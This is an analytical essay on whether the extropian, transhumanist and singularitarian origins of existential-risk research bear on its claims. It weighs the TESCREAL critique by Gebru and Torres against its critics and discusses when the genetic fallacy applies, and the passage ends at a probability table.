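# Judging arguments from the extropian and singularitarian origins of existential-risk research

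## Existential-risk research and the mailing lists it is traced to

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the arrival of machines more capable than people. Most of its institutions date from after 2000. Several of the people who built them spent part of the 1990s on internet mailing lists where enthusiasts for future technology argued about life extension, machine intelligence and free markets.

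Critics say the field still carries the assumptions of those lists. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once shared the field's outlook, trace its ideas through the lists to the transhumanist movement, and from there to eugenics, the programme of improving human populations by controlling heredity. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, extends the charge to everyone trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. It claims that racism, classism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists "remain widespread" in that effort.

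Defenders answer that origins prove nothing. *Against TESCREALISM*, an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth. The essay complains that, by Torres's reasoning, having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would make its author a eugenicist too.

Neither answer is right in every case, because people pick up bad assumptions from their teachers as well as good ideas from teachers who also hold bad ones.

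### What the names mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This definition includes disasters that leave people alive, such as a dictatorship that never ends.

Most of the other names in the dispute come from TESCREAL, an acronym Gebru and Torres use for seven movements that they treat as a single bundle. The T stands for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, was libertarian and formed in the late 1980s around a magazine and then a mailing list. Singularitarians believe that machines more intelligent than humans will transform the world, an event they call the Singularity, and that people should work to bring it about well. Cosmists, the C, look forward to minds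 spreading through space and remaking the universe, but cosmism plays little part in what follows.

The rationalist community is the network that grew around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the site LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

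The TESCREAL bundle includes both beliefs and groups of people, which makes it awkward to treat as one thing. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, argued that its seven parts form a single entity extended over time, because each grew out of earlier ones and the same people were repeatedly involved. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepted part of this. People in Silicon Valley who disagree strongly about AI often share premises that an outsider would find startling, such as that the future will get very strange very soon. But an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman, and Brennan thinks Torres repeatedly treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it.

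Even short definitions of extropianism are contestable. Brennan defines it by its hopes for space settlement and posthuman minds and leaves out its libertarian politics. Anyone who starts from that definition will look for the movement's legacy in a different place from someone who starts from the politics.

### The extropian list

Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote under the name Tom Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. Bell coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Bostrom (2005) recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that More had moved to California from Britain and had changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself to keep improving. The Observer (1995) reported in a cover story that More, while a student at Oxford, had been the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American organisation that freezes the dead in the hope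 that later medicine can revive them.

The magazine led to an organisation, the Extropy Institute, but accounts differ on when it was founded. Bostrom gives 1992. Globaia, a science-visualisation group, gives 1988 in its simplified summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, but that is the year the magazine began. In *Support our future*, the letter announcing the Institute's closure under its 2006 strategic plan, its president Natasha Vita-More wrote that More and Bell had formed it in 1990. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* also gives 1990. The Institute's own date deserves the most weight. The founders may not have formally registered it until 1992, which would explain Bostrom's date, but this is a guess.

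*Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), a recruiting notice that More posted to the mailing list, dates the list to 1991, though in a later message he wrote "1991 or 1992". According to the notice, Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome "genetic, biological, psychological, cultural, and neurological limits". It describes a magazine that covered anti-ageing drugs, artificial wombs, machine intelligence, encryption and how to abolish income tax, and a June 1995 conference in Santa Monica whose keynote speaker was Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research. Ordinary membership cost $30 a year in the United States.

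The early extropian movement was plainly libertarian. More promised readers the latest on "living free of state control", and one of his founding principles was "spontaneous order", the idea that free individuals and markets organise themselves better than governments can. He later replaced that principle with "open society", which Bostrom reads as a step away from the movement's early libertarianism. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) described extropianism as a particular "brand" of transhumanism, so even More accepted that a person could be a transhumanist without being an extropian.

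A name in the list's archive is decent evidence that someone met these ideas but weak evidence that he held them, and the critics' account sometimes needs more than that. Bostrom, who was there, remembers the list as a hangout for people who liked futuristic ideas "but who were not necessarily joiners", and says the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly". The Institute's membership figures are consistent with his account. In December 1999 More (1999), in *Extropy Institute needs you!*, told subscribers that almost 1,000 people had taken up free electronic membership, while paying membership had fallen below its level of three years earlier. He attributed this to the Institute having given nearly everything away to non-members. Bostrom has an interest in playing down how committed people on the list were, but More had none, since he was asking for money.

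The archive survives partly because members thought posterity would want it. When Yudkowsky believed somebody had thrown the old messages away, he protested in capital letters that they were part of humanity's heritage and would be source material for future schoolbooks. More told him to relax, since he had kept practically all of them. Grigg (1999), in *What are your thoughts on the place of extropianism in history?*, imagined historians writing volumes about the transhumanists, including biographies of Bostrom. Later readers instead went to the archive for evidence against its contributors, above all a racist email that Bostrom sent to the list in 1996. Participants had not always expected outside readers. In a message about the archive, More recalled that the list had "always been private" until a recent change.

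In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded a second organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, which took the name Humanity+ ten years later. They wanted a home for transhumanists of all political views. By Bostrom's account, they also wanted something more academically respectable, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. Bostrom was describing his own motives, but the association's founding still makes it harder to trace the later field directly to extropian politics, because Bostrom, one of the two main figures linking them, had set up an alternative to the extropians' organisation before the field existed.

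### From the lists to the institutes

Bostrom's paper on existential risks appeared in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had grown out of the World Transhumanist Association. The paper gave the field its central concept and a list of dangers to study. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which he directed until the university closed it in April 2024. He lists Anders Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars in transhumanist circles in the mid-1990s. Sandberg later became a researcher at the institute, and Hanson was an associate.

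Yudkowsky worked outside the universities. On 1 September 1999 he asked the extropian list who had founded groups like the Extropy Institute, where their early money came from, and how they found volunteers and became non-profits. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," he wrote in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999). His email signature included the lines "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity". The following year he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Records of a founder asking for a model to copy are unusual, and this one ties the later institute to the extropian one more firmly than shared membership would. But he asked for organisational advice, and the message contains no doctrine beyond the signature.

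Yudkowsky also started his own mailing list at the beginning of the 2000s. Its name, SL4, stood for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how strange a future a person could contemplate without alarm. Virtual reality was near the bottom of the scale and the Singularity was at the top. SL4 was for people who already took superhuman machines seriously and wanted to discuss the consequences, whereas the extropian list also covered topics such as tax policy and diet supplements. Much of the early argument about how to make such machines safe took place on SL4, among a small, self-selected group.

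From 2006 he wrote essays on human reasoning for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and in 2009 he moved them to a new site, LessWrong, which became the centre of the rationalist community. Effective altruism took shape in the same years around two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who drew on Peter Singer's arguments about poverty. The Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011. *Against TESCREALISM* answers the charge that effective altruism has eugenic roots by tracing the movement to MacAskill, Ord and Singer, none of whom, its author says, is a eugenicist. Over the next decade, however, many effective altruists came to treat existential risk as a leading cause, and the field grew with their money and recruits.

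The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge followed in 2012. Two of its three founders, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, had made their careers in conventional academic subjects. The third was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to rationalist causes. So by then a person could enter the field through a physics department, a charity or a blog without ever having heard of extropy.

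The name for the bundle, TESCREAL, came last. DAIR dates its coinage to 2023, and Torres explained it in print that June, before the journal *First Monday* published the paper with Gebru in 2024.

### Yudkowsky's change of position

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted superhuman machines as soon as possible. The signature on his September message linked to his essay on the meaning of life. It argued roughly that nobody knows what is ultimately worth doing, and that since a mind far more intelligent than ours would be better placed to find out, the sensible thing in the meantime is to build one. The Singularity Institute began in that spirit, aiming to bring about the Singularity.

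The argument depends on an unstated assumption that a mind intelligent enough to discover what is worth doing would then do it. Yudkowsky rejected this assumption within a few years. By 2001 he was writing about how to design a machine whose goals would be friendly to human beings, a task that makes little sense if intelligence brings good goals with it. In 2008 he published a series of autobiographical essays on Overcoming Bias that treated his earlier confidence as a serious error. He now held that a machine could be extremely good at achieving aims that had nothing to do with people.

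By 2023 he had gone much further. He wrote in *TIME* that building such a machine under anything like current conditions would kill "literally everyone on Earth", and he called for an international halt, with military strikes on rogue data centres as a last resort. Brennan considers his reasoning no different from the calculations policymakers around the world have made since 1945. Torres thinks he is ready to risk nuclear war for a distant utopia, and cites his remark that enough survivors would leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday".

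Defenders can point out that a founder examined an assumption from his extropian years and publicly rejected it, even though doing so hurt his pride somewhat. That counts against any claim that the early assumptions simply persisted. Torres replies, in effect, that the doomer and the enthusiast are still arguing within one worldview. Torres has a point, because Yudkowsky gave up the belief that a superintelligent machine would be good but kept the beliefs that such a machine is possible, that it would decide the future of the species, and that this future ought to extend beyond Earth. His biography can't show whether those remaining beliefs are well founded.

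### The order of the steps

The first step in judging the critics' argument is to write out its premises and conclusion, because "rooted in eugenics" can mean several things of very different strength. The second is to ask when a belief's origin counts against it. Since it sometimes does, the history also needs checking, including the field's predecessors that had nothing to do with the extropians.

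Even an accurate history of the mailing lists doesn't settle whether existential-risk research inherited anything from them. Evidence can come from comparing the wording of founding texts with that of present ones, and from tracing how people, money and training moved from one institution to the next. If existential-risk research did inherit an assumption, the next step is to check which of the field's conclusions hold without it. Statistics, human genetics, birth control, conservation and spaceflight can serve as comparisons, because all of them had founders whose views their successors would rather not defend.

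## Stating what the origins are supposed to show

Suppose the critics have the history exactly right. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, transhumanists started the extropian list, and people from the list went on to found existential-risk research. Someone could accept all of that and still ask what follows from it. There are at least five conclusions a critic might want to draw:

1. The field's claims are false.
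2. Its members are not justified in believing them, whether or not they are true.
3. Its concepts still contain the founders' assumptions.
4. Its people and institutions still share the founders' attitudes.
5. The field owes some acknowledgement of its past.

The history alone supports none of these conclusions. Each needs an extra premise, and the premises differ so much in kind that good evidence for one can be useless for another.

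A critic who argues that a claim is false because of its origins has to assume that beliefs from that source are mostly false. Showing that the source is careless isn't enough, because careless people are sometimes right. For example, people might believe for terrible reasons that machines more capable than humans could wipe us out, and the claim might still be true. The critic's assumption seems hard to defend for a whole field's claims about viruses, warheads and software.

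Showing that members lack justification is easier, because the critic doesn't have to show that they are wrong. The critic does need to know how present members came by their beliefs, and whether they have independent grounds, meaning reasons that would remain without the historical source. This varies from person to person. Someone who began to worry on SL4 because the clever people there were worried has less justification than a machine-learning researcher who began to worry after watching her own systems misbehave.

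A critic who says the concepts are tainted has to name the assumption that taints them, find it in the concepts as people use them now, and show that it came from the founders. Torres proposed one in Truthdig, writing that to reduce existential risk means, by definition, to make a utopia of astronomical value more likely. That fits one half of Bostrom's definition, the loss of humanity's potential, much better than the other half, extinction. A person can want to stop a virus from killing everyone without having any view on what posthumans should do with the galaxy. But somebody has to say what "potential" means, and in 2002 Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures" in his list of existential risks. He worried that if intellectually talented people went on having fewer children, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". That assumption is relevant to eugenics, and a reader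 can check current texts to see whether it is still part of the concept.

For the claim about people and institutions, the extra premise is evidence about current people and institutions. History may explain an attitude, but only after someone has found that they hold it.

The demand for acknowledgement rests on the moral premise that a successor takes on some duties from whatever it grew out of. Under this premise, a field could be right about everything, and full of people who find eugenics repellent, and still owe the public a plain account of where it came from. But the critic has to show that the field is a successor in the sense that carries these duties. A pandemic researcher who came from an epidemiology department, for example, might fairly question whether she has inherited any.

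The word "legitimacy" can blur these distinctions. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes a dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people intend. According to the paper, some on the present-harms side argue that the TESCREAL ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment research. Intellectual legitimacy seems to concern whether beliefs are justified, while moral legitimacy could concern present attitudes, an unpaid debt, or both. The paper also reports a rival explanation for the worry about extinction: elites dwell on it because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. This also explains a belief by its cause, but the cause is the elites' present comfort, and the explanation doesn't depend on any link to eugenics.

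### The argument of Gebru and Torres

Gebru and Torres made their case at length in *First Monday* in April 2024. They divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and had declined by the 1970s. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and biotechnology made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation instead of by breeding. Set out in steps, with one premise that they leave unstated, the argument runs roughly like this:

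1. First-wave eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and racism, classism, ableism and similar attitudes drove them.
2. Eugenicists of the twentieth century developed transhumanism.
3. The other movements in the bundle are closely tied to transhumanism, so they all share a "common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics". Their present communities also overlap.
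4. These ideologies provide much of the motive for building AGI.
5. So the values behind much of the push for AGI have their roots in eugenics.
6. (Unstated) Values with such roots bring the founders' attitudes along with them, unless somebody removes those attitudes.
7. So many of the old discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.
8. As a result, people in that movement build systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and they use the language of safety to evade accountability.
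9. Separately, nobody can properly test a system for safety when it has no defined use.
10. So researchers should stop trying to build AGI and work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

The ninth step doesn't depend on any of the others. Gebru and Torres put it before the history in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted. They argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific application, but can't do the same for something as undefined as AGI. This objection would be just as strong if Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", had never taken any interest in eugenics. Anyone who wanted to answer it would have to discuss test design.

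Gebru and Torres use the history to explain why so many people treat building a general system as an unquestioned goal if nobody can show that such a system is safe. This is a respectable use of a genealogy, because they first give a reason to think the goal is bad and then explain how people came to hold it anyway. But the explanation can't replace the reason. A reader who thinks engineers can test general systems well enough will see nothing to explain, and will take the eugenics as an interesting fact about some of the people involved.

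Torres's step from the ideologies to the motive for building AGI is weaker than its wording suggests. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive" and expect AGI to please their shareholders, but thinks this is only part of the explanation. There is evidence that the ideologies also matter. Jaan Tallinn, whom Torres counts as a prominent TESCREAList, was an early investor in DeepMind. Anuja Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2025) reports the paper's claim that sympathetic billionaires, some of whom have since lost their fortunes, have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle. These facts show that believers helped to start and fund the race to build AGI, but not whether it would continue without them, now that so many people who have never read Bostrom expect to get rich from it.

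Gebru and Torres also make a concession that weakens the seventh step, which is that many people who work on AGI don't subscribe to these worldviews and may not realise how close their own views are to them. If the old attitudes are passed on with the ideologies, it is unclear how people who don't hold the ideologies would acquire them. Perhaps the attitudes are in the goal itself, in what the builders count as intelligence and whose intelligence they set out to copy. That is a good answer and may be partly right, but it is about a concept, while the seventh step was about people.

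The argument so far concerns the movement to build AGI. Gebru and Torres take the further step of applying it to existential-risk research by treating the promise of an AGI utopia and the warning of an AGI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, goes further. It cites them for the claim that the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement connect to second-wave eugenics. It then claims that the bundle relies on first-wave conceptions of IQ and, following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, that the humanity its members hope to liberate leaves out Black and marginalised people. The claim about roots is historical, but the claim about IQ concerns what the bundle's concepts contain now, so it would need its own support even if the history were beyond dispute. Neither of these two claims applies to existential-risk research on engineered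 pathogens or nuclear winter, which doesn't require measuring intelligence.

### What "remain widespread" would take

Gebru and Torres claim that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread today, but they make this claim about two different groups. In the abstract, the attitudes are widespread "within the movement to build AGI". In the body of the paper, as Jaiswal quotes it, they are "pervasive within the TESCREAL community". The movement to build AGI includes thousands of engineers with no interest in transhumanism, and the TESCREAL community includes people who give away their salaries to buy malaria nets, so we can learn rather little about either group from evidence about the other.

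Jaiswal lists three methods behind the paper: reading primary sources by leading figures, gathering investigative reporting on projects and financial ties, and drawing on secondary literature about eugenics and transhumanism. These are sensible ways to trace where ideas and money came from, but poor ways to find out how common an attitude is, since leading figures are by definition unusual.

Globaia's digest of the paper includes messages from 1996 in which leading extropians ranked races by intelligence, and others from list members who worried that the media would brand transhumanists as racists and neo-eugenicists. Bostrom's remarks on dysgenic pressures date from 2002. The messages are strong evidence of what some extropians thought in 1996, but they can't show that anyone thinks it now. A claim that such views "remain" needs evidence from both then and now.

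Some of the evidence is recent and deserves more attention than the old emails get. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported in 2023 that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a score for ranking people called PELTIV, or "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". A candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them. Working on AI safety raised the score, while working on global poverty or climate change lowered it. This is the right kind of evidence because it is specific and concerns an institution. It suggests that at least some people at the centre of effective altruism thought it fair to rank their colleagues by measured intelligence, which is uncomfortably close to how the old eugenicists thought. But one organisation's trial can't show how many effective altruists would have approved, and a preference for high IQs is better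 evidence of the classism and ableism in Gebru and Torres's list than of the racism, xenophobia or sexism.

Bostrom's apology is also recent. When his 1996 email came to light in 2023, he apologised for using a racial slur but, Torres notes, did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. He was then running the field's best-known institute, so his words are stronger evidence about the field's institutions than the same words from an obscure member would be. Torres generalises from cases like this with some care, granting that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views but arguing that the most influential figures often champion them. Torres may well be right, but critics could better defend the claim that these views are influential than the claim that they are widespread.

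Gebru and Torres also use the phrase "as a result" to link the attitudes to the eugenic roots. This causal claim needs a comparison. Suppose engineers at banks and defence firms, who have never met a transhumanist, turn out to be just as classist as engineers at AGI companies. The attitudes at AGI companies would still be real and worth fighting, but descent from eugenics would not explain them. None of the paper's three methods could provide such a comparison.

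### One entity extended over time

Torres's 2023 essay gives three reasons for treating the movements as one: their shared descent from eugenics, their overlapping membership, and a picture of them as a single entity that has existed since the late 1980s.

The overlap is real, but its size depends on who counts as a TESCREAList. Early in the essay, a TESCREAList is someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle". Later Torres redefines the word to cover anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition is much wider. A churchgoer who donates through an effective altruist charity and reads LessWrong would satisfy it, and so would many of the bundle's critics. An attitude could be common among people who endorse the whole bundle and rare among people with two links to it, so evidence about one group doesn't justify conclusions about the other.

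Torres compares the growth of the movements to suburban sprawl, which leaves "a conurbation of movements" with no clear borders between them. The comparison is good, and it limits what one can prove by treating the movements as a single entity. A city can last for centuries while its residents, industries and politics all change. City governments do sometimes apologise for what long-dead councillors did, so this kind of continuity gives some support to a demand for acknowledgement, but almost none to a claim about what the movements' present members think.

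By Torres's account, extropianism is mostly defunct, having merged into its successors and passed on to them its commitment to "perpetual progress", "self-transformation", "rational thinking" and "intelligent technology". Nothing in that list concerns race, who should have children, or the extropians' free-market politics. If this is what the extropians passed on, their successors inherited a contestable optimism about technology, which one can criticise without mentioning Galton.

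Torres also argues that transhumanism is itself a form of eugenics, called "liberal eugenics", in which people choose enhancements for themselves or their children and the state imposes nothing. Some defenders of enhancement accept the label. But this charge is about what transhumanists want today, so its truth doesn't depend on whether Huxley presided over the British Eugenics Society. A critic who makes it still has to argue that chosen enhancement is wrong. The horror people rightly feel at forced sterilisation doesn't automatically apply to chosen enhancement, because the force was a large part of what made sterilisation horrible.

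### The replies

Ozy Brennan responds to the claim about attitudes by distinguishing the premises of a conversation from the beliefs of the people in it. Brennan imagines a medieval peasant who wants to understand American politics. Republicans and Democrats would tell the peasant that they disagree about nearly everything. The peasant would notice that both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting and that the same laws should apply to everyone, and would reasonably want a word for these shared premises. "TESCREAL" can be that kind of word for a confused visitor to Silicon Valley. But nobody could work out a particular senator's beliefs from the phrase "liberal democracy", and the people Brennan describes also differ in what they believe. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics while giving a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets, and others worry about AI but reject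 the population ethics that often comes with it.

This is a strong reply to anyone who infers a person's attitudes from the company they keep, but it doesn't answer the claim about concepts, and if anything it helps the critics. Brennan thinks much of Silicon Valley shares an outlook that its members seldom state and often can't see, and critics of the concepts are looking for just this kind of unnoticed, inherited assumption. One of Brennan's examples is the idea that minds descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars, which is a moral view as well as a prediction, and one that a great many people don't hold. The essay doesn't discuss eugenics, so it also has no bearing on what the field might owe for its past.

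Brennan does touch on the question of truth, saying that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Someone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. On this view, they can settle the disagreement by asking how likely such AI is and how dangerous it would be, and tracing the intellectual origins of the field won't help. That seems right but incomplete. The essay's closing attack on Torres for wanting to end economic growth and technological innovation is irrelevant to all five conclusions, because Torres could be wrong about growth and still be right about what existential-risk researchers have inherited.

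James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied from the left. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they complain that critics imagine a toxic, reactionary bundle promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites, and they argue that this kind of explanation always misleads. They also think the critics lump together philosophies that contradict one another. They were still making the case in July 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, which discussed the problems with both the acronym and "bourgeois futurism".

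Gebru and Torres draw on manifestos, public archives and published donations. "Conspiracy theory" is the wrong term for most of what they do, because a conspiracy theory needs secret coordination. Anyone can check that Bostrom and Yudkowsky moved through several of these movements. The term fits some of Gebru and Torres's allies better. *Against TESCREALISM* quotes Dave Troy, a writer for the *Washington Spectator*, inviting readers to judge the TESCREAL ideologies by their "alignment with Eurasianism and Putin's agenda", which does sound like a conspiracy theory.

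Hughes and Sennesh's reply is stronger against the idea of a single driver. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, thinks delaying AI will cause deaths, while Yudkowsky thinks building it under present conditions will kill everyone. They don't seem to be promoting the same thing, which weakens the argument that the ideologies drive the race for AGI, and with it the claim about shared attitudes. But the reply doesn't defend believers who lack good grounds, since people can make the same mistake without conspiring. Nor does it answer the call for acknowledgement. Hughes could describe Huxley's part in eugenics on his institute's website without admitting to any plot, and he and Sennesh may be close to doing so, since they want a left futurism that fixes the flaws in these philosophies.

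*Against TESCREALISM* combines two replies that should be considered separately. One is that effective altruism has no eugenic ancestry. If that is true, it rebuts all five conclusions as applied to effective altruism, but it doesn't defend existential-risk research, whose central concept came from Bostrom.

The other reply grants the history for the sake of argument and denies that anything follows from it. Its sharpest point is that critics treat "coming out of" something as if it passed down the whole chain, so that one eugenicist at the start infects every later movement "like a virus". A grandchild of extropianism does descend from whatever extropianism descended from, but it doesn't automatically inherit the same attitudes. Each link needs its own evidence that the attitude was passed on, and the unstated sixth step in Gebru and Torres's argument passes over this requirement. The essay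 adds that the philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics and nobody rejects everything that came from him. It also mentions Brian Tomasik, who belongs to the milieu but mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering, and who opposes both creating digital minds and colonising the universe.

These points count against anyone who thinks the origins make the field's claims false, but it is less clear that Gebru and Torres think so. They don't cite Huxley's eugenics in their abstract as evidence that AI won't destroy humanity. They infer from the origins that certain attitudes persist. When they support this by pointing to the PELTIV score or to approving citations of Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism, they aren't arguing from origins, so calling that evidence a genetic fallacy doesn't refute it.

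The author also says that he and most of the effective altruists he knows couldn't define about half of the seven movements. This is decent evidence that they never signed up to those movements, but weak evidence that they took nothing from them, because people often pick up assumptions without learning who first held them. The author's unfamiliarity with the word "cosmism" is therefore compatible with Brennan's invisible worldview.

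Defenders of the field can also argue from origins. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the critics a genealogy of their own. It claims that when Gebru and Torres accuse the movements of dreaming of an earthly paradise, they are repeating theological and ideological arguments from the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and about postmillennialism, the Christian belief that a long golden age will come before Christ's return. Even if this is true, a defender who wants to discount their criticism on these grounds needs the same extra premises that the critics needed, and will have as much trouble finding them.

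A critic can also make many objections without appealing to origins, as Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, does in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. Becker covers much of the same history as Torres and dislikes these movements as much, but many of his objections are physical. Mars has toxic soil and very little protection from radiation, and energy use can't keep growing exponentially for long in a universe with finite supplies. These points bear directly on whether some of the futurists' claims are true, and they would apply equally if the futurists' movements had unobjectionable origins. They also leave much of existential-risk research unaffected, since the danger of an engineered virus, for example, doesn't depend on whether people can colonize Mars. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who edited the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom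 in 2008, has reviewed the book. His connection with Bostrom is a reason to check his arguments closely, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could live on Mars.

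## Deciding when a belief's origin counts against it

People who warn against the genetic fallacy argue that a claim's truth depends on the thing it describes, not on the biography of the person making it. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Kevin Klement (2002) gives the example of a cat on a mat. Anyone who believes the cat is there is right, whether he is a priest or a convict, and whether he got the belief by looking at the mat or from a blow to the head.

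Even if a belief's origin makes no difference to whether it is true, it can make a large difference to how confident people should be in it when they can't check it themselves. If someone's only information about what is on a mat comes from a man with a head injury, she should take the injury into account. Most people are in roughly her position with existential-risk research, because they can't check the arguments.

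### Discovery and justification

Philosophers probably began to speak of a genetic fallacy in the 1920s or 1930s. Klement says that the name first described a mistake about science, confusing the logical structure of a theory with its history, and cites a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. A few years later the philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms still used for this distinction, the context of discovery and the context of justification.

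The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene is a ring from a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was part of how he discovered the idea, but the justification for it is how benzene behaves in a laboratory. A chemist who rejected the ring because of the snake would have confused discovery with justification.

Textbooks have since broadened the term "genetic fallacy", but they disagree about how far. Some apply it to any evaluation of a belief by its origin, favourable or not, and others only to attempts to discredit a belief. Klement points out that one author defines the fallacy as an attack on a belief's source but then explains that origins are irrelevant, which would also rule out praising the source. The wider definition is fairer, since it covers both critics who dismiss the fear of superintelligent machines because extropians had it first and defenders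 who recommend it because the people who had it first were brilliant.

Scalambrino (2018), in *Genetic Fallacy*, defines the fallacy as arguing for a conclusion "based solely on origin". The word "solely" matters because a belief's origin can be part of a good argument when something connects that origin to whether the belief is true.

In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in which a belief's origin has no bearing on whether it is true. He writes that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and that the tobacco industry brought this up when Western countries later considered their own bans. This was a bad argument, because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and we would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed. Similarly, a person who has a proof that there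 is no largest prime number can ignore whether she was drunk when she first believed it, or whether her teacher was a Nazi.

In both examples, the belief has a justification that doesn't depend on how it was discovered, but many beliefs don't have one. Boudry describes people at a séance who rest their hands on a cup and watch it spell out what they take to be messages from the dead. Psychologists explain that the participants are moving the cup themselves, with tiny muscle movements they don't notice. The moving cup was the participants' only evidence, so this explanation leaves them no reason to believe that the dead were talking, though it doesn't strictly prove that there are no ghosts.

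A commenter under the essay objected that a belief's origin can't affect its truth, even when nobody has any evidence for it. That is correct, but it doesn't help the people at the séance decide what to think. Boudry goes too far the other way when he denies any principled distinction between reasons for a belief and its causes, since his own example of the drunken mathematician depends on that distinction. But the same thing can be both a reason and a cause. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) says he believes his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a decent reason for it.

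### Reliable, unreliable and anti-reliable sources

Klement describes eight patterns of argument that use a belief's origin without committing any fallacy. In the simplest, the fact itself caused the belief. If the cat being on the mat caused me to believe it is there, my belief must be true. This argument is valid but almost useless, because nobody can know that the cat's position caused my belief without already knowing where the cat is.

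A more practical pattern of argument appeals to the process that produced a belief. Someone with good eyesight who looks at a medium-sized object in daylight from a few feet away is nearly always right about what it is, so a belief she forms that way is probably true. Klement also allows for less direct causes. If a doctor believes a patient has measles because she saw a rash, and that kind of rash usually means measles, her belief is probably true.

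It is much harder to use a belief's origin as evidence against it. If a man settles a yes-or-no question by shaking a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, his belief is unjustified. But the toy is right about half the time, so learning where his belief came from is a reason to ignore it, not to think it false. Klement puts wishful thinking in the same class. Hoping to live for a thousand years may lead people to believe that medicine will soon cure ageing, but their hope is not evidence for or against that belief.

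A critic can show that a belief is false from its origin only if the source is *anti-reliable*, meaning that it produces mostly false beliefs. Such sources are rare. Klement imagines mirrors arranged so that a cat under the mat appears to be on top of it, and teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, who will usually be wrong if their parents are usually right.

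He also mentions people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions, but this example is less straightforward. If an astrologer says that a client will marry a red-haired dentist in March, the prediction is very probably false, because nearly all detailed predictions are. It would be just as improbable if the client had made it up herself. Similarly, we should doubt a futurist's detailed scenario for the next thirty years because so many parts of it could go wrong, and we should doubt it equally if we found it in a government report.

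To decide whether a belief's origin counts against it, we have to ask whether the source is more likely to produce the belief if the belief is true than if it is false. Counting how many of the source's beliefs are false isn't enough.

### Working the numbers

For illustration, a reader might give a claim a 10 percent chance of being true before hearing what some community thinks of it. The community might consider a thousand claims that look equally plausible, of which 100 are true and 900 are false.

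| When the community believes a claim | True claims it believes | False claims it believes | Chance that a claim it believes is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often whether true or false | 60 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 10% |
| Twice as often when true | 60 of 100 | 270 of 900 | about 18% |
| Half as often when true | 30 of 100 | 540 of 900 | about 5% |

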